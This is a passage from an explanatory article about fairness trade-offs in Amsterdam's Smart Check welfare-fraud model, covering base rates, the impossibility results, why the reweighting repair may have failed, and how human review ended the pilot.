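Both can be true because the groups had different base rates, meaning the share of applications that staff considered worth investigating. Wrongly flagged people made up 17.68 per cent of all non-Dutch applicants and 43.88 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants not worth investigating. Those not worth investigating were therefore 40.3 per cent of all non-Dutch applicants, which leaves a base rate of 59.7 per cent. The same calculation gives a base rate of 47.0 per cent for Dutch applicants.

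Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how these quantities are linked. If p is the base rate and FDR the false discovery rate, then

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × FDR / (1 − FDR) × (1 − miss rate).

The first factor is 1.48 for non-Dutch applicants and 0.89 for Dutch applicants. If both groups had the same false discovery rate and the same miss rate, the other two factors would be equal, so the false positive rate would have to be 1.67 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. Since the Dutch rate was 25.86 per cent, the non-Dutch rate would be about 43 per cent, which is almost exactly the actual rate.

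So when base rates differ, a model that flags some people correctly and others wrongly can't have the same false discovery rate, false positive rate and miss rate in both groups. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for risk scores, except when base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. This result also applies to scores that people assign.

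Lighthouse goes further and calls it "mathematically guaranteed" that reducing the gap in false positive rates will increase the gap in false discovery rates, in flagging rates or in both. The theorem rules out exact equality on all three measures at once, but not improvement on several. The thought experiment is a counterexample to Lighthouse's claim, because the gap in false discovery rates stays the same and every other gap in the table shrinks. Its policy would be a poor one, since it treats people differently because of their nationality and misses more applications with real problems. The trade-off did occur in Amsterdam, where the gap in false discovery rates grew after reweighing.

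Small gaps on all three measures may be achievable, since *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) found that many models can come close to equality on all of them even when base rates differ moderately. But passing a set of tests doesn't prove a model fair. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that if two groups' data differ at all, a model can meet every criterion on a finite list and still violate another. The violated criterion might, however, concern a difference that nobody considers unfair.

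The city's own measure, the false positive share, could be equal for both groups while non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation were still more likely to be wrongly flagged than their Dutch counterparts. This is because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants had applications that needed no investigation. If the false positive share had been 13.70 per cent in both groups, the false positive rate would have been 34.0 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 25.9 per cent for Dutch ones.

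Wrongful investigations harm people, and officials chose this measure because they wanted each group to bear the same burden. Someone who thinks every applicant with a sound application should face the same risk, whatever their nationality, would choose the false positive rate instead. Officials cannot determine which measure is right from the model's curves or the theorem.

### Why the repair may have failed

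In mid-2023 the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, but was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men.

The difference between women and men could be partly due to chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 13 per cent of the men, it would have wrongly flagged about 104 men and 127 women, a difference of only 1.6 standard errors. The reversal by nationality may be less likely to be due to chance, since Lighthouse describes that gap as substantial.

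The model probably produced the extra flags because staff had labelled more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. If 7 per cent was also the true share among new applicants, and the training share was 50 per cent, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real probability of about 9 per cent. Lighthouse points out that the city could easily have raised the cut-off, but finds the change in the direction of the bias harder to explain.

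The repair may have fitted the old records too closely, because the city calculated its weights from past investigations. If the difference between nationalities was larger in those records than among new applicants, the weights would have overcorrected and shifted wrongful flags onto Dutch people. The earlier fairness figures may also have been a poor guide to the pilot, because the base rates of 59.7 and 47.0 per cent are much closer to the training data than to the 7 per cent whom caseworkers flagged.

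Doubtful labels could also make the bias appear to reverse. Investigators decide which flags were wrong, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. Suppose the model flags 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch applicants, and 40 in each group have sound applications. If biased investigators clear all 40 Dutch applicants but wrongly find fault with 10 of the 40 non-Dutch ones, the records will show 40 wrongful flags for Dutch applicants and 30 for non-Dutch applicants. The model would then seem biased against Dutch applicants, even though it wrongly flagged 40 people in each group.

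Researchers have seen a similar problem in hiring data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study by Sariola and colleagues in which resampled data seemed to reach parity on the usual measures, but audit-study data still showed a disparity of about 10 per cent.

Officials could read Smart Check's curves throughout, but the curves don't show whether an investigator judged an old case fairly or whether new applicants resemble past ones. The city could have checked the labels by having several investigators judge the same files without seeing the applicants' nationality. It could also have checked whether the reweighting worked by testing the model on a new random sample of applications, including ones the model did not flag.

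### Whether human review worked

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. This was partly thanks to human review, as the city kept measuring after release and acted on what it found within months. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, by contrast, the national government used an algorithm to look for fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years.

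But the Participation Council had asked the city to stop 20 months earlier, and by the time the new biases appeared, real applicants had faced investigations. The city had also spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months to refine the model. One attempt at reweighing had failed, but more time might have produced a lasting correction. De Zwart thought the project was wrong in principle, because officials would use data on past behaviour to judge what people might do in future.

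People were much better at detecting bias here than at removing it. They detected it by comparing outcomes between groups, not by reading the model's curves, and missed the effect on parents because they had not compared outcomes for that group.

The discrimination continued after the project ended, because Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whom its own test had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that going back to them was also a decision. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said its members had always considered the existing process discriminatory. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times, according to the Pulitzer Center's account from June 2025.
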